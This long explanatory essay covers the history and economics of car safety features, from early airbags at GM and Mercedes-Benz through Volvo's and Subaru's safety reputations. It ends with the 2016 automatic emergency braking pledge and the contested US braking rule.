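Mercedes-Benz had a different idea of what the airbag was for. At an American hearing in May 1975, its representative said the company saw the airbag "as a supplement" and not as a complete system. He described a three-point belt with a tensioner, which pulls the strap tight in a crash, and a 60-litre bag in the steering wheel. The company had hoped to begin field tests in autumn 1975, but it launched much the same combination five and a half years after the hearing.

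Mercedes-Benz delivered the first cars with airbags to customers in December 1980. It built just over 100 more in January and February 1981 and showed the system at the Amsterdam motor show in February. The driver's airbag and belt tensioner together cost DM 1,525.50, about two-thirds of what the company had charged for ABS in 1978. Mercedes-Benz extended the option to all its cars in 1982, made the tensioners standard in the front seats by 1984, and offered a passenger airbag from early 1988. The passenger airbag held almost 170 litres and took up the whole glove compartment, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Protective airbags*. The driver's airbag became standard on every model in October 1992.

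### Why one option died and the other survived

Neither price nor early sales explains the difference. GM charged $225 for its airbags, just under 4 per cent of the price of a car costing $6,000, a plausible price for a large Oldsmobile or Buick. The Mercedes-Benz option would have been 3.8 per cent of the price of the mid-sized 260 E of 1984, and probably no more than that for an S-Class. GM's option included two airbags, while Mercedes-Benz's included one airbag and belt tensioners. At the pace of its first two months, Mercedes-Benz would have sold some 600 airbags a year, less than a fifth of GM's yearly average.

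Sales of 600 airbags a year were enough for Mercedes-Benz because it was introducing them on its most expensive cars, as it had done with ABS, and could wait for them to spread. GM had tooled up to make 100,000 a year and was losing money on each one. Its buyers were also well off, but they were buying large cars during an oil crisis, often from dealers who advised against airbags. By the summer of 1984, Mercedes-Benz was selling all the airbags it could supply in the United States.

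Whether the airbag supplemented the belt or replaced it mattered for both engineering and law. An airbag that replaces the belt must stop an unbelted adult by itself. In 1973 a panel of four GM engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes and judged that lap and shoulder belts would have saved 31 per cent of the victims, airbags alone 18 per cent, and airbags with lap belts 29 per cent. Allstate criticised the sample as biased, and NHTSA estimated in 1977 that an airbag alone would prevent 40 per cent of deaths. Later evidence seems to support the GM panel. A 1996 NHTSA analysis found that belts cut the risk of a moderate or worse injury by 49 per cent, and belts with an airbag cut it by 60 per cent. Its estimate for the airbag alone was 18 per cent, which was too small to distinguish from chance in that sample.

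Still, the Americans who wanted a substitute for the belt were partly right. NHTSA credits airbags with saving 23,127 drivers in the United States by January 2009, and about 60 per cent of them were not wearing belts. Unbelted drivers die so much more often that even modest protection saves many of them. Mercedes-Benz could more easily ignore unbelted drivers in Germany, where most drivers obeyed the belt law.

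The threat of a mandate also weighed on GM, but not on Mercedes-Benz at home. Every airbag GM sold strengthened the case for a rule that would have forced it to fit them in millions of cars. By April 1976 it also faced five lawsuits over its bags. Mercedes-Benz's success in the United States still owed something to regulators, even if its original decision to adopt airbags did not. It made the driver's airbag standard on all its American cars by the 1986 model year, six years before it did so everywhere and just after the US government had adopted a rule that would soon require some form of automatic protection. Albaum also credits Raymond Peck, who ran NHTSA in the early 1980s, with keeping the airbag industry alive through persuasion and government contracts.

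### Chrysler's standard airbag

Lee Iacocca, who had devised Ford's "56 for 56" offer, met President Nixon with Henry Ford II in April 1971 and complained about the cost of airbags. Nixon then told an aide to stop the airbag rule, and the Department of Transportation postponed it. In May 1988 Iacocca, by then head of Chrysler, announced that the company would make driver's airbags standard, and Chrysler bought full-page advertisements headlined "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?"

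A 1984 rule required every 1990 car sold in the United States to protect front-seat occupants automatically, unless enough states passed strict belt laws first. By 1988 that had become very unlikely, so Chrysler had to install some form of automatic protection. Since March 1987, a driver's airbag and an ordinary passenger belt had been enough to comply, which let carmakers put off the harder problem of the passenger airbag until 1993.

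The rule allowed Chrysler to fit automatic belts instead of airbags. Ford's version, a belt that a motor drew across the occupant, added about $150 to the cost of a car. Only 27 per cent of new cars had a driver's airbag in 1990, so most carmakers complied with some kind of belt. Chrysler, the smallest of the three big American firms, saw airbags as a feature it could advertise, while its rivals treated them as a burden. Ford responded a month later by announcing driver and passenger airbags as standard in the 1989 Lincoln Continental. I think the rule explains the timing, but Iacocca was responsible for Chrysler's choice of airbags and perhaps for how quickly Ford responded.

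Making the bag standard also helped Chrysler avoid GM's problem, because customers did not have to ask for it. Ford had offered a driver's airbag as an $815 option on its modest Tempo and Topaz, and by May 1987 it had sold 1,453. Dealers had to order the cars specially and showed little interest. Donald Petersen, Ford's chief executive, wrote to every dealer himself, and the company cut the price to $295 for a time.

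News of crashes then began to help sell airbags. In March 1990 two Chrysler LeBarons with airbags collided head-on in Culpeper, Virginia. Both drivers walked away, although only one had fastened his belt, and Chrysler built a television campaign around the accident. By the 1994 model year 91 per cent of car models had airbags. Mannering and Winston (1995) conclude that carmakers offered them because buyers were willing to pay for them, and increasingly so as such stories spread. In Europe, where no law required airbags, observers expected 40 to 50 per cent of new cars to have a driver's airbag by 1995. That is good evidence that by then demand could put airbags in cars without a law. But much of the demand came from experience in America, where far fewer cars would have had airbags without the rule.

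### The people airbags killed

A bag that comes out at 30 km/h or more is dangerous to anyone already leaning against it. Engineers knew this long before the public did. GM's Klove and Oglesby discussed children and "out-of-position" occupants in *Special Problems and Considerations in the Development of Air Cushion Restraint Systems* (1972), and reported good results with dummies the size of three-year-olds. At the same conference, another research team, funded by GM, showed that a bag could kill a baboon placed too close to it.

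Supporters of airbags played down the danger to children. In 1975 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety looked at 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping malls and found only 123 sitting where a bag would strike them early in its inflation. That is under 3 per cent, but with passenger airbags in tens of millions of cars, it would still put many children at risk. When GM raised the problem again in 1979 as a reason to delay, the head of NHTSA replied that its scope was very narrow. GM announced within three months that it had the problem under control, so her doubts about its motives were understandable.

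By 1 June 1998, NHTSA had counted 105 deaths that airbags had caused in low-speed crashes. About 75 million American vehicles had driver's airbags by then, and 47 million had passenger airbags. Forty of the dead were drivers. Thirty of these drivers were women, including 12 who were no taller than 5 feet 2 inches, and 22 of the 40 apparently weren't wearing seat belts. The other 65 were passengers, and all but four were children or infants. Forty of the 48 children were apparently unrestrained. Ten of the 13 infants were in rear-facing seats, which put the baby's head right beside the bag.

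NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,639 drivers and 189 passengers up to March 1997. The counts of deaths and lives saved cover different periods, but the driver's bag was clearly worth having, while the passenger bag had killed one person for every few it saved. The passenger bag did net harm to children. In 1996 the insurers' institute found that deaths among front passengers under ten in frontal crashes were 33 per cent higher than expected, and NHTSA put the increase at 13.5 per cent for those under 13.

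The American approach to belts probably made this worse. The federal standard tested whether a car could protect an unbelted dummy in a 30 mph barrier crash, which required a large bag and a fast inflator. Many European carmakers fitted bags 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and studies of small samples of European crashes found none of the serious injuries seen in the United States. Bag size may not fully explain the difference, because Mercedes-Benz and Volvo used full-sized bags in Europe too, and European passengers were more likely to wear belts.

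Carmakers fitted airbags with weaker inflators and finer fabric, and added tethers, straps inside the bag that limit how far it reaches towards the face. The insurer State Farm found in 1994 that all types of minor injury were less frequent with these changes. Mercedes-Benz and BMW set separate firing thresholds for belted and unbelted occupants, and Mercedes-Benz later used inflators that fire in two stages, according to the severity of the crash. In 1997 NHTSA relaxed its test so that carmakers could use less powerful bags.

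The simplest remedy was to put children in the back seat. Since December 1991, NHTSA had warned parents not to put rear-facing child seats in front of an airbag. In a national survey in June 1996, 59 per cent of people knew that an airbag could endanger a child in the front seat, but only 27 per cent mentioned moving the child to the back.

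## Did a reputation for safety make money for carmakers?

General Motors lost money on its airbag option, while Chrysler built an advertising campaign on its standard airbags. For an early adopter to profit from safety, buyers must pay more for a feature than it costs to fit, and the evidence that buyers pay for safety is fairly good. A reputation for safety must also bring in sales or higher prices beyond what the equipment itself would earn, but hardly anyone has measured this effect. Finally, the firm must keep its advantage after rivals fit the same equipment, and equipment that rivals can buy or copy rarely gives a lasting lead.

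### What buyers paid for airbags

Economists call the most that buyers would pay for a feature their willingness to pay. The easiest way to estimate it is to ask them. *Air bags are accepted despite lingering questions*, in Quirk's, reports a survey for *Prevention* magazine and General Motors in which 44 per cent of American adults said they would pay an extra $500 for a car with an airbag, up from 29 per cent in 1990. But 38 per cent considered accidental inflation a serious problem. People answering a survey don't have to spend the money, and surveys from Ford's 1956 campaign had already found that more people praised safety than ordered belts.

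Mannering and Winston found demand for airbags among car buyers and took it as a reason to doubt the value of safety regulation. But under the 1984 rule the usual alternative to an airbag was an automatic belt, which many people disliked, so a preference for the airbag doesn't show what buyers would have paid if the law had required neither.

Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, used the spread of airbags under the American rules to estimate how much airbags added to the price of a used car. They compared prices within each model, from two years before it gained a driver's airbag to two years after it gained a passenger's, because cars with and without airbags differed in other ways. Those with a driver's airbag were 22 percentage points more likely to have anti-lock brakes and were 94 pounds heavier. They took prices from two trade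 guides and adjusted for the age of the car and, in some versions, for other equipment such as automatic belts.

They estimated that a driver's airbag added between $2,000 and $7,800 to the price of a used car in 1991, in 2010 dollars. The upper figure is hard to believe. The average used car in their data cost about $13,000, and the $815 that Ford had charged for the option in 1987 was worth about $1,560 in 2010 money. Their price data also begin only in 1993, so the figures for 1991 come from running a trend backwards. The later estimates have firmer support:

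| Position among buyers, by value placed on a driver's airbag | Estimated premium (2010 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Keener than three-quarters of buyers | 1,900 to 8,100 |
| Median | 1,100 to 4,000 |
| Less keen than three-quarters of buyers | −1,100 to +400 |

The method behind this table assumes that the keenest buyers set the price while airbags were rare, and that less interested buyers set it as airbags became common. It implies that the typical buyer would have paid a good deal for an airbag, but that a sizeable minority would have paid to avoid one. The economists suspect that this minority distrusted the technology, which is plausible given the publicity about children and short drivers killed by airbags.

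Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner judged whether the typical buyer paid a sensible amount by comparing the premium for a driver's airbag with the risk it removed. The airbag prevented about 20 deaths a year for every million cars. Over a car's ten remaining years, that is 200 deaths per million cars, or 0.0002 per car. If buyers pay $2,000 for the airbag, they are paying $2,000 ÷ 0.0002, or $10 million, for each death prevented, which economists call the value of a statistical life. The published version of the study (2015) puts the median at $9 million to $11 million. This is within the range that earlier research had found from wages in dangerous jobs, so buyers as a group did not obviously undervalue the driver's airbag.

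Buyers were less careful in valuing the passenger's airbag. It prevented only about 4 deaths a year per million cars, because the passenger seat is often empty, yet the median buyer paid roughly as much for it as for the driver's. People seem to have paid for the idea of an airbag, or for treating the family equally, rather than for a calculated reduction in risk. This is partly good news for carmakers, since a feature can sell well without saving many lives. But the study measured the premium on used cars, so it doesn't show how much of that value the carmaker collected when the car was new.

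### What a good crash test does for sales

Since 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has crashed cars into barriers and published ratings. Buyers can use these to compare protection before they buy, which they could not do in the 1950s. The institute wants to know whether buyers notice the ratings.

In August 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) released the first results of a harder test, in which only the outer part of the car's front strikes the barrier. The Volvo S60 was one of two models to earn the top rating. In May 2013 the institute tested small sport utility vehicles (SUVs); the Subaru Forester did best and the Jeep Patriot was among the worst. According to *Consumer Response to Vehicle Safety Ratings*, researchers then telephoned dealers for all three makes. IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* says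 dealers reported that Forester sales had risen 14 per cent and sales of all Subarus 11 per cent, while Jeep's were flat and the Patriot's fell 2 per cent. The institute's president, Adrian Lund, concluded that "Safety sells."

This is weak evidence. Dealers were estimating from memory, and those with a good rating to sell had reason to be optimistic about its effect. Subaru had also launched a redesigned Forester that spring. The 11 per cent rise across the whole range could mean that one good result helps a brand's other models, as the institute suggested, or that Subaru was growing anyway. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, the research paper on the Subaru and Jeep survey, overstates the evidence when it concludes that a more crashworthy design increases sales.

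*Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) uses much better data, covering every new vehicle registered in Texas from 2014 to 2019, and a cleverer method. The institute gives its "Top Safety Pick" award to vehicles that reach set grades in up to eight tests, and it changes those grades almost every year. In 2017, for example, one test had no minimum grade, but in 2018 the award required at least "acceptable" on it. A vehicle could therefore win the award in one year while another with identical results missed it in a different year. By holding test results constant, Duong and Scott separated the effect of the award from the effect of being a better car.

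They found that the award raised a model's sales by about 11 per cent, which would take a typical model's market share from 0.6 per cent to roughly 0.66. As a check, they tested whether the rules of earlier years, which no longer mattered to buyers, predicted sales, and found no significant effect. Some of the 11 per cent comes from advertising, since makers and dealers promote the award as soon as they get it. The institute announces its awards after carmakers have set list prices, so in the short run carmakers gain extra sales rather than a higher list price.

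An 11 per cent gain in sales limits how much a carmaker can afford to spend to win the award. Suppose it earns a margin *m* on each car before adding equipment that costs *c* per car, and keeps the price the same. It breaks even when 1.11 × (*m* − *c*) = *m*, so *c* is about a tenth of *m*. With a margin of $2,000, it could spend just under $200 a car. Seat belts would have cost well under that limit, and Mercedes-Benz's first anti-lock brakes would have exceeded it. Even $200 is generous, because Duong and Scott compared models of the same make in the same city and year. Some of the extra buyers may have switched from another of the maker's own models, which would earn it little.

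The same feature of the study removes any effect of the brand's name. If Texans trusted Volvo more than Chevrolet, that trust applied to every Volvo, so the comparison cancels it out. The best available estimate of a safety award's effect on sales therefore doesn't measure what a reputation like Volvo's is worth.

### Volvo's commercial record

Volvo is the standard example of a carmaker that prospered through safety, but its early American advertising emphasized toughness. In the 1960s the agency Carl Ally told drivers to treat the car as if they hated it. Safety became the main theme later, mostly under another agency, Scali, McCabe, Sloves.

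The sales figures give the story only limited support. The table compares Volvo with Subaru, a Japanese make that began advertising safety much later. Shares are of all new cars and light trucks sold in the United States, and all figures are rounded.

| | 1986 | 2004 | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo sales | 113,000 | 139,000 | 56,000 | 125,000 |
| Volvo share (%) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
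| Subaru sales | 183,000 | 187,000 | 514,000 | 668,000 |
| Subaru share (%) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Volvo has held less than 1 per cent of the American market for as long as it has been famous there for safety. A small share is not a failure for a maker of fairly expensive cars, which can live on higher margins. Volvo's American sales have risen and fallen with whether it had a new car of the kind buyers wanted, rather than with its reputation. They peaked in 2004, soon after it launched its first SUV, the XC90. By 2014 that model was 12 years old and sales had collapsed, though Americans still thought of Volvo as safe. Sales recovered after a new XC90 arrived in 2015.

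The price of Volvo as a company fluctuated even more. Ford bought the car business from the Volvo group in 1999 for $6.45 billion and agreed in 2010 to sell it to the Chinese carmaker Geely for $1.8 billion, of which it received about $1.5 billion. Volvo's flotation in Stockholm in 2021 valued it at about $18 billion, but by mid-2025 its shares had lost more than half their value. Ford had bought Volvo in a boom and sold it just after a financial crisis. In 2008 it had also sold Jaguar and Land Rover, neither of them known for safety, to India's Tata for less than half of what it had paid. Volvo's reputation for safety did not protect its value when the market fell. There is also little sign that it caused the rise under Geely, which paid for new models and gave Volvo a stronger base in China.

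Volvo Cars sold a record 763,000 cars worldwide in 2024 and about 710,000 in 2025. In the second quarter of 2025 it made an operating loss after writing off 11.4 billion kronor (about $1.2 billion), mainly on two electric models affected by delays and American tariffs.

### The monster truck

A reputation for safety can also be a liability, because people judge the firm against it. In 1990 Volvo ran an advertisement in which a monster truck called Bear Foot drove over a row of estate cars and crushed every roof except the Volvo's. The attorney general of Texas, where the advertisement was filmed, found that the crew had reinforced the Volvo's roof with wood and steel and cut through roof supports on some of the other cars.

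Volvo withdrew the advertisement, published corrections in newspapers and paid Texas about $316,000 for the cost of the investigation. Its advertising agency, Scali, McCabe, Sloves, gave up the account, worth some $40 million a year. In 1991 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, obtained $150,000 each from Volvo and Scali. Volvo said it had been re-creating a real event in Vermont, where one of its cars had survived such a truck, but viewers thought they were watching a test.

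The payments were trivial for a carmaker. Volvo's American sales fell in 1991, but so did most carmakers', because the country was in recession, so the fall is not evidence that the scandal lost Volvo customers. Volvo's reputation remained largely intact. The episode shows how highly the firm's advertising agency valued a vivid proof of safety.

### Subaru

Subaru grew far faster than Volvo. In 2008 it began a long-running American advertising campaign built on the word "love", which combined dogs, families and the outdoors with accounts of crashes that Subaru owners had survived. In one commercial, the people who dealt with a wrecked car said, one after another, that its occupants had lived. From 2012 Subaru also sold EyeSight, a camera system that could brake the car by itself, and in 2013 it could also cite the Forester's test result.

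Subaru's sales rose from 188,000 in 2008 to about 700,000 in 2019. No study separates the effect of safety from other possible causes, though Subaru's marketing encourages the idea that safety brought the growth. In these years the company also made larger cars designed for American buyers and offered all-wheel drive as standard on nearly everything it sold, and it started from a small base. If Duong and Scott's estimate of an 11 per cent gain from a safety award is right, awards could explain only a small part of the rise.

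The comparison shows that buyers don't trust only the carmaker that was first with safety equipment. Subaru pioneered neither the seat belt nor the airbag, yet it persuaded several times as many Americans to buy its cars as Volvo did.

### Careful drivers and safe cars

Volvo's reputation also rests partly on the belief that people seldom die in its cars. Even where the records support this belief, they do not prove that the cars are the only reason, because a safe reputation attracts careful drivers.

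Suppose that careful drivers die at a rate of 50 a year per million cars and other drivers at 150, whichever car they drive, and that 70 per cent of Volvo drivers are careful, compared with 30 per cent of the drivers of an ordinary car that protects them equally well.

| Deaths a year per million cars | Careful drivers | Other drivers | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo (70% careful) | 50 | 150 | 80 |
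| Ordinary car (30% careful) | 50 | 150 | 120 |

Suppose a Volvo is no safer than an ordinary car, but its death rate is a third lower because it attracts more careful drivers. If Volvo then improved the car enough to cut every driver's risk by 20 per cent, its death rate would be 47 per cent below the ordinary car's. The raw comparison would therefore more than double the real benefit. Getting the correct figure requires comparing careful Volvo drivers with careful drivers of ordinary cars, and doing the same for less careful drivers.

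The invented numbers exaggerate the effect for clarity, but there is good reason to think it exists. In the 1978 government survey, Volvo drivers wore belts more than twice as often as drivers generally. If a belt halves the risk of death, that difference alone would make Volvo drivers' death rate 14 per cent lower than that of drivers generally, even in identical cars. Volvo deserves part of the credit, because its belt reels and reminders got more people to buckle up. Rohlfs and colleagues found that families whose cars had airbags were slightly older, earned more and had about half a year more schooling than families without them.

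The most direct evidence comes from *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006), which followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996 and matched a survey of their circumstances and cars to the state's accident records. About 270 of them switched to a car with an airbag, and about as many to one with anti-lock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to switch. After allowing for this, the economists found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and they suggest that drivers offset the extra safety by driving faster.

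Their finding about who buys safety equipment is better supported than their finding about its effects. They did not observe how fast anyone drove. Their sample contained 614 accidents with only property damage, 16 with a possible injury and 16 with an evident injury or worse. Airbags protect people in serious crashes, and 16 such crashes are probably too few to show a benefit of the size that NHTSA has measured nationally.

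Safer cars can also attract riskier drivers. Peterson and Hoffer (1994) examined insurance records for car models from 1989 to 1991 and found that injury and collision losses usually rose, relative to other models, after a model gained an airbag. Drivers may have become less careful, or people who expected to crash may have sought out airbags. Duong and Scott likewise suspect that drivers of award-winning vehicles get into more dangerous crashes. After trying to correct for this, they estimated that an award-winner cuts the risk of death in a two-car collision by 160 per cent. A cut of more than 100 per cent is impossible, so that estimate needs more data or a different model.

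A low death rate can reflect a car's drivers as well as its design. In 2015 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted driver deaths in recent models and found none in the Volvo XC90. It also found none in eight other vehicles, including a Honda minivan and a Kia SUV. Minivans and family SUVs tend to carry parents with their children, and those parents have reason to drive gently.

### Why the lead did not last

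In the airbag study, the premium on a driver's airbag fell by between $330 and $1,080 a year, in 2010 dollars, and by the early 2000s it had disappeared or turned negative. Part of the decline came from less interested buyers entering the market. Either way, a carmaker that could charge extra for an airbag in 1990 could not do so in 2000, when every new car had one.

A carmaker stops earning extra money from a safety feature sooner if it makes the feature standard, because it can no longer tell which buyers want the feature and charge them for it, and buyers soon stop asking about it. Volvo got its reputation for safety largely by making the seat belt standard, which meant it gave up charging for the belt separately.

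Suppliers sold the same safety equipment to rival carmakers, as Bosch did with anti-lock brakes. A carmaker that pays a supplier to develop a part usually gets it a year or two before its rivals, whose orders then lower the part's cost. Mercedes-Benz could accept this short lead because it sold expensive cars to people who wanted new features early, and it could move on to the next device.

Published crash tests also removed the advantage of having a long record of safety research, which newcomers could not match. After 1995 a firm with no such record could design a car to do well in the tests and advertise the same award as Volvo. Because an award draws buyers away from models without one, the gain shrinks as more models qualify. If every car in a class wins, each maker has paid for the equipment and none has gained on the others. When the institute raises its requirements, it restores the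 distinction for a while, but makers have to earn it again each time. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Teoh and Nolan, 2026) bases its estimate of the programme's public benefit on the same trend, the growing proportion of vehicles on the road that are rated good.

Buyers could also get protection without choosing a safety brand, by buying a heavier vehicle. The institute's frontal ratings compare only vehicles of similar weight, and in a collision between two cars the heavier one usually protects its occupants better. But earlier research that Duong and Scott cite found that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the risk of death in the other vehicle by up to 47 per cent. The spread of SUVs from the 1990s offered the protection of a heavier vehicle to customers who might once have considered a Volvo estate.

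In research for its safety label, NHTSA found that consumers called vehicle safety very important, but many admitted to taking it for granted. They believed manufacturers in general were making safer cars than ever, to sell more of them and avoid lawsuits.

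## What made other carmakers follow, and how long did they take?

Buyers can take safety for granted because the equipment that early adopters introduced slowly spread to almost every new car. Swedish law required the three-point belt ten years after Volvo first fitted it, and anti-lock brakes took 33 years to spread from the Mercedes S-Class to every new American car.

### The lags for five features

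Numbers in brackets are years since the first sale. No country has a full record for all five features, so each entry names its market, and the lags are only roughly comparable.

| Feature and early adopter | First sold | Standard on the early adopter's cars | On most new cars | Required on all new cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point belt, Volvo | 1959 | 1959, front seats, Scandinavia (0) | 1966–69, Sweden (7–10) | 1969 models, Sweden (10) |
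| Anti-lock brakes, Mercedes-Benz | 1978 | 1992 (14) | 1994, US (16) | 2011, US, through the ESC rule (33) |
| Driver's airbag, Mercedes-Benz | 1980 | 1992 (12) | By 1994, US (14) | 1997, US (17) |
| Stability control (ESC), Mercedes-Benz | 1995 | 1999 (4) | 2009–11, US (14–16) | 2011, US (16) |
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB), Volvo | 2008 | By 2017 (9 at most) | By 2020, US (12 at most) | 2024, EU (16); 2029 or later, US (21 or more) |

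The Swedish dates are the firmest, because Bohlin's 1981 paper lists Volvo's steps and the legal requirements in two appendices. Volvo introduced rear belts three years before Swedish law required them, front belt reels six years before and rear reels four years before. Bohlin called the Swedish law on fitting belts "an echo" of what Volvo had done. Germany was slower. According to the DPMA, it required belts in new cars from January 1974, 15 years after Volvo made its belt standard. American rules required a shoulder strap in the front seats from 1968, but for several years carmakers could fit it separately from the lap strap.

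The delay in adopting airbags is measured here from Mercedes-Benz's introduction of them. Counting from General Motors' 1974 cars would add six years. The 1984 American rule let carmakers fit automatic belts instead of airbags, and Congress did not require airbags until a 1991 law, which applied to all cars built from September 1997. The American rule on electronic stability control (ESC) took effect in stages, starting with 55 per cent of each maker's 2009 models, and the EU required ESC in every new car from late 2014.

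Volvo is in the table for AEB because it made City Safety, a low-speed system, standard on the XC60 in 2008. Honda had already offered a car in Japan that could brake by itself in 2003, but Volvo made the feature standard, as it had with the seat belt.

Of the five features, only anti-lock brakes reached most new cars without a rule or formal promise in force. They were also the only feature that carmakers later dropped from the standard equipment of some models.

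### Suppliers, expensive makes and ratings

Suppliers wanted more than one customer, so they sold safety features to other carmakers, as Bosch did with anti-lock brakes. They also improved the equipment that early adopters had introduced. Around 1965 the Swedish belt maker Autoliv designed a swivelling sleeve for two-door cars, where the stowed front belt could trip people getting out of the back, and both Volvo and Saab adopted it. Some suppliers asked for regulation. According to Bohlin, the Swedish authority issued its 1967 test rules for belt reels at the strong request of manufacturers that had developed good ones and wanted official approval.

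Expensive makes tend to copy one another first, since their buyers can afford the equipment, but price does not explain every case. NHTSA reported that in the production year ending in August 2017, Mercedes-Benz fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB) to 96 per cent of its American cars, Audi to 73 per cent, BMW to 58 per cent and Ford to 2 per cent. Porsche and Jaguar Land Rover did not offer AEB that year, while Toyota, which sells mostly to ordinary families, fitted it to 1.4 million vehicles, more than any other maker.

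Insurers gain from fewer crashes because they pay for the damage. The IIHS, the American insurers' institute, found that automatic emergency braking (AEB) halves rear-end crashes and that a warning alone prevents almost a third of them. Carmakers can use such findings in advertising, and regulators can cite them.

Published crash-test results put pressure on every carmaker at once. NHTSA released its first results in 1979, the IIHS began rating cars in 1995 and Euro NCAP followed in 1997. At first, all three tested only how well a car protected people in a crash. NHTSA was slow to cover equipment that prevents crashes. It added collision warnings to its list of recommended technologies in 2011 and decided in 2015 to add automatic braking starting with 2018 models, but the list did not affect a car's star rating.

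Carmakers can also slow a ratings programme. In late 2024 NHTSA decided to add pedestrian AEB and three other driver aids to its programme, starting with 2026 models. In April 2025 a group that represents nearly all the big carmakers complained that the agency had not published its procedures for pedestrian crash tests, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025). NHTSA then delayed the changes by one model year (Federal Register, 2025).

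The IIHS does not have to follow a regulator's procedures and has moved faster than regulators. It made pedestrian detection a condition of its awards, which raise a model's sales, and in 2023 it added a night-time test to the requirements for its highest award.

### The promise of 2016

In September 2015 ten carmakers promised to put automatic emergency braking (AEB) and a collision warning in nearly all their American vehicles. By March 2016, 20 carmakers had made the promise, and together they sold more than 99 per cent of the country's cars and light trucks. NHTSA and the IIHS brokered the agreement, which set a deadline of September 2022 for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds and September 2025 for those up to 10,000 pounds.

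The standard was low. In two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, the car had to slow by at least 10 mph in one or at least 5 mph in both. It did not have to come to a stop or detect pedestrians.

In January 2016 Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen petitioned NHTSA to require AEB and a system that adds force when the driver brakes too gently, instead of relying on carmakers' voluntary promise. They argued that the promise was unenforceable and set a lower standard than NHTSA's own tests. Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Demand Federal Agency Act on Auto Safety Petition* calls the promise a "backroom deal" that let carmakers avoid federal rules. NHTSA refused a year later, arguing in the Federal Register (2017) that a standard written too early could hold back a fast-changing technology and that a rule often took six to ten years to reach every new vehicle.

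All 20 companies kept the promise for the lighter vehicles. The table combines NHTSA's first progress report with later figures from IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Each year runs from September to August.

| Share of light vehicles with AEB (%) | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| Volvo | 68 | 100 | 100 |
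| Toyota | 56 | 95+ | 95+ |
| General Motors | 20 | 73 | 98 |
| Fiat Chrysler, later Stellantis | 6 | 96 | 96 |
| Kia | 5 | 94 | 100 |
| Ford | 2 | 98 | 98 |
| Porsche | 0 | 70 | 96 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 75 | 99 |

Volvo's 68 per cent is misleading because every Volvo had low-speed automatic emergency braking in 2017, but about a third lacked the warning that the promise also required.

Some carmakers adopted automatic emergency braking long before they had to. In 2018 alone, NHTSA reported, Nissan raised the share of its vehicles with the system from 14 per cent to 78 per cent, and Toyota reached 90 per cent. In December 2020, IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) listed ten companies that had met the pledge's target. Four of them, Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo, had met it a year earlier.

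The other carmakers waited for the deadline. In 2020, five of the 20 still fitted autobrake to fewer than half of their vehicles. Stellantis went from 43 per cent in 2021 to 96 per cent in 2022, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022), and General Motors, Porsche and Jaguar Land Rover each closed a gap of about 25 percentage points in the final year.

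Carmakers had until 2025 to equip heavier pickups and vans, three years longer than for lighter vehicles. In 2023 General Motors fitted AEB to 98 per cent of its lighter vehicles but 6 per cent of its heavier ones. Ford fitted it to 78 per cent of its heavier vehicles and Stellantis to 47 per cent, while Mercedes-Benz and Nissan fitted it to all of theirs. The IIHS measures the 2025 target across a company's whole output, so General Motors had already met it even though 94 per cent of its heavier vehicles lacked AEB.

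The promise was not clearly faster than a law would have been. The last company complied about seven and a half years after March 2016, within the six to ten years estimated for a rule. But that estimate was NHTSA's own, and the eventual rule took longer than the promise had.

### The American rule and the lawsuit

In November 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to write a standard for crash-avoidance technology, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), by the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown, sets out its terms. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians by day and in the dark. It must also apply the brakes when it is about to hit a vehicle at up to 90 mph or a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. Large carmakers had until September 2029 to comply, and small ones until 2030.

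This test is far harder than the one in the promise. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so stopping from 62 mph removes nearly ten times as much energy as slowing from 25 to 15 mph (62² ÷ (25² − 15²)). A car braking hard from 62 mph needs about 50 metres to stop, so the system has to recognise the obstacle from farther away than that.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French version of a Reuters report. With about 16 million new vehicles a year, that is about $22 per vehicle. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most carmakers, called the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology. NHTSA left the rule largely unchanged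 after the companies petitioned, and on 17 January 2025 the Alliance asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

Three days later the new Trump administration froze pending regulations. In February the court suspended the case at the government's request, and the Alliance did not object. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* sounds like a final decision, but the extension is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule. The lawsuit is still pending.

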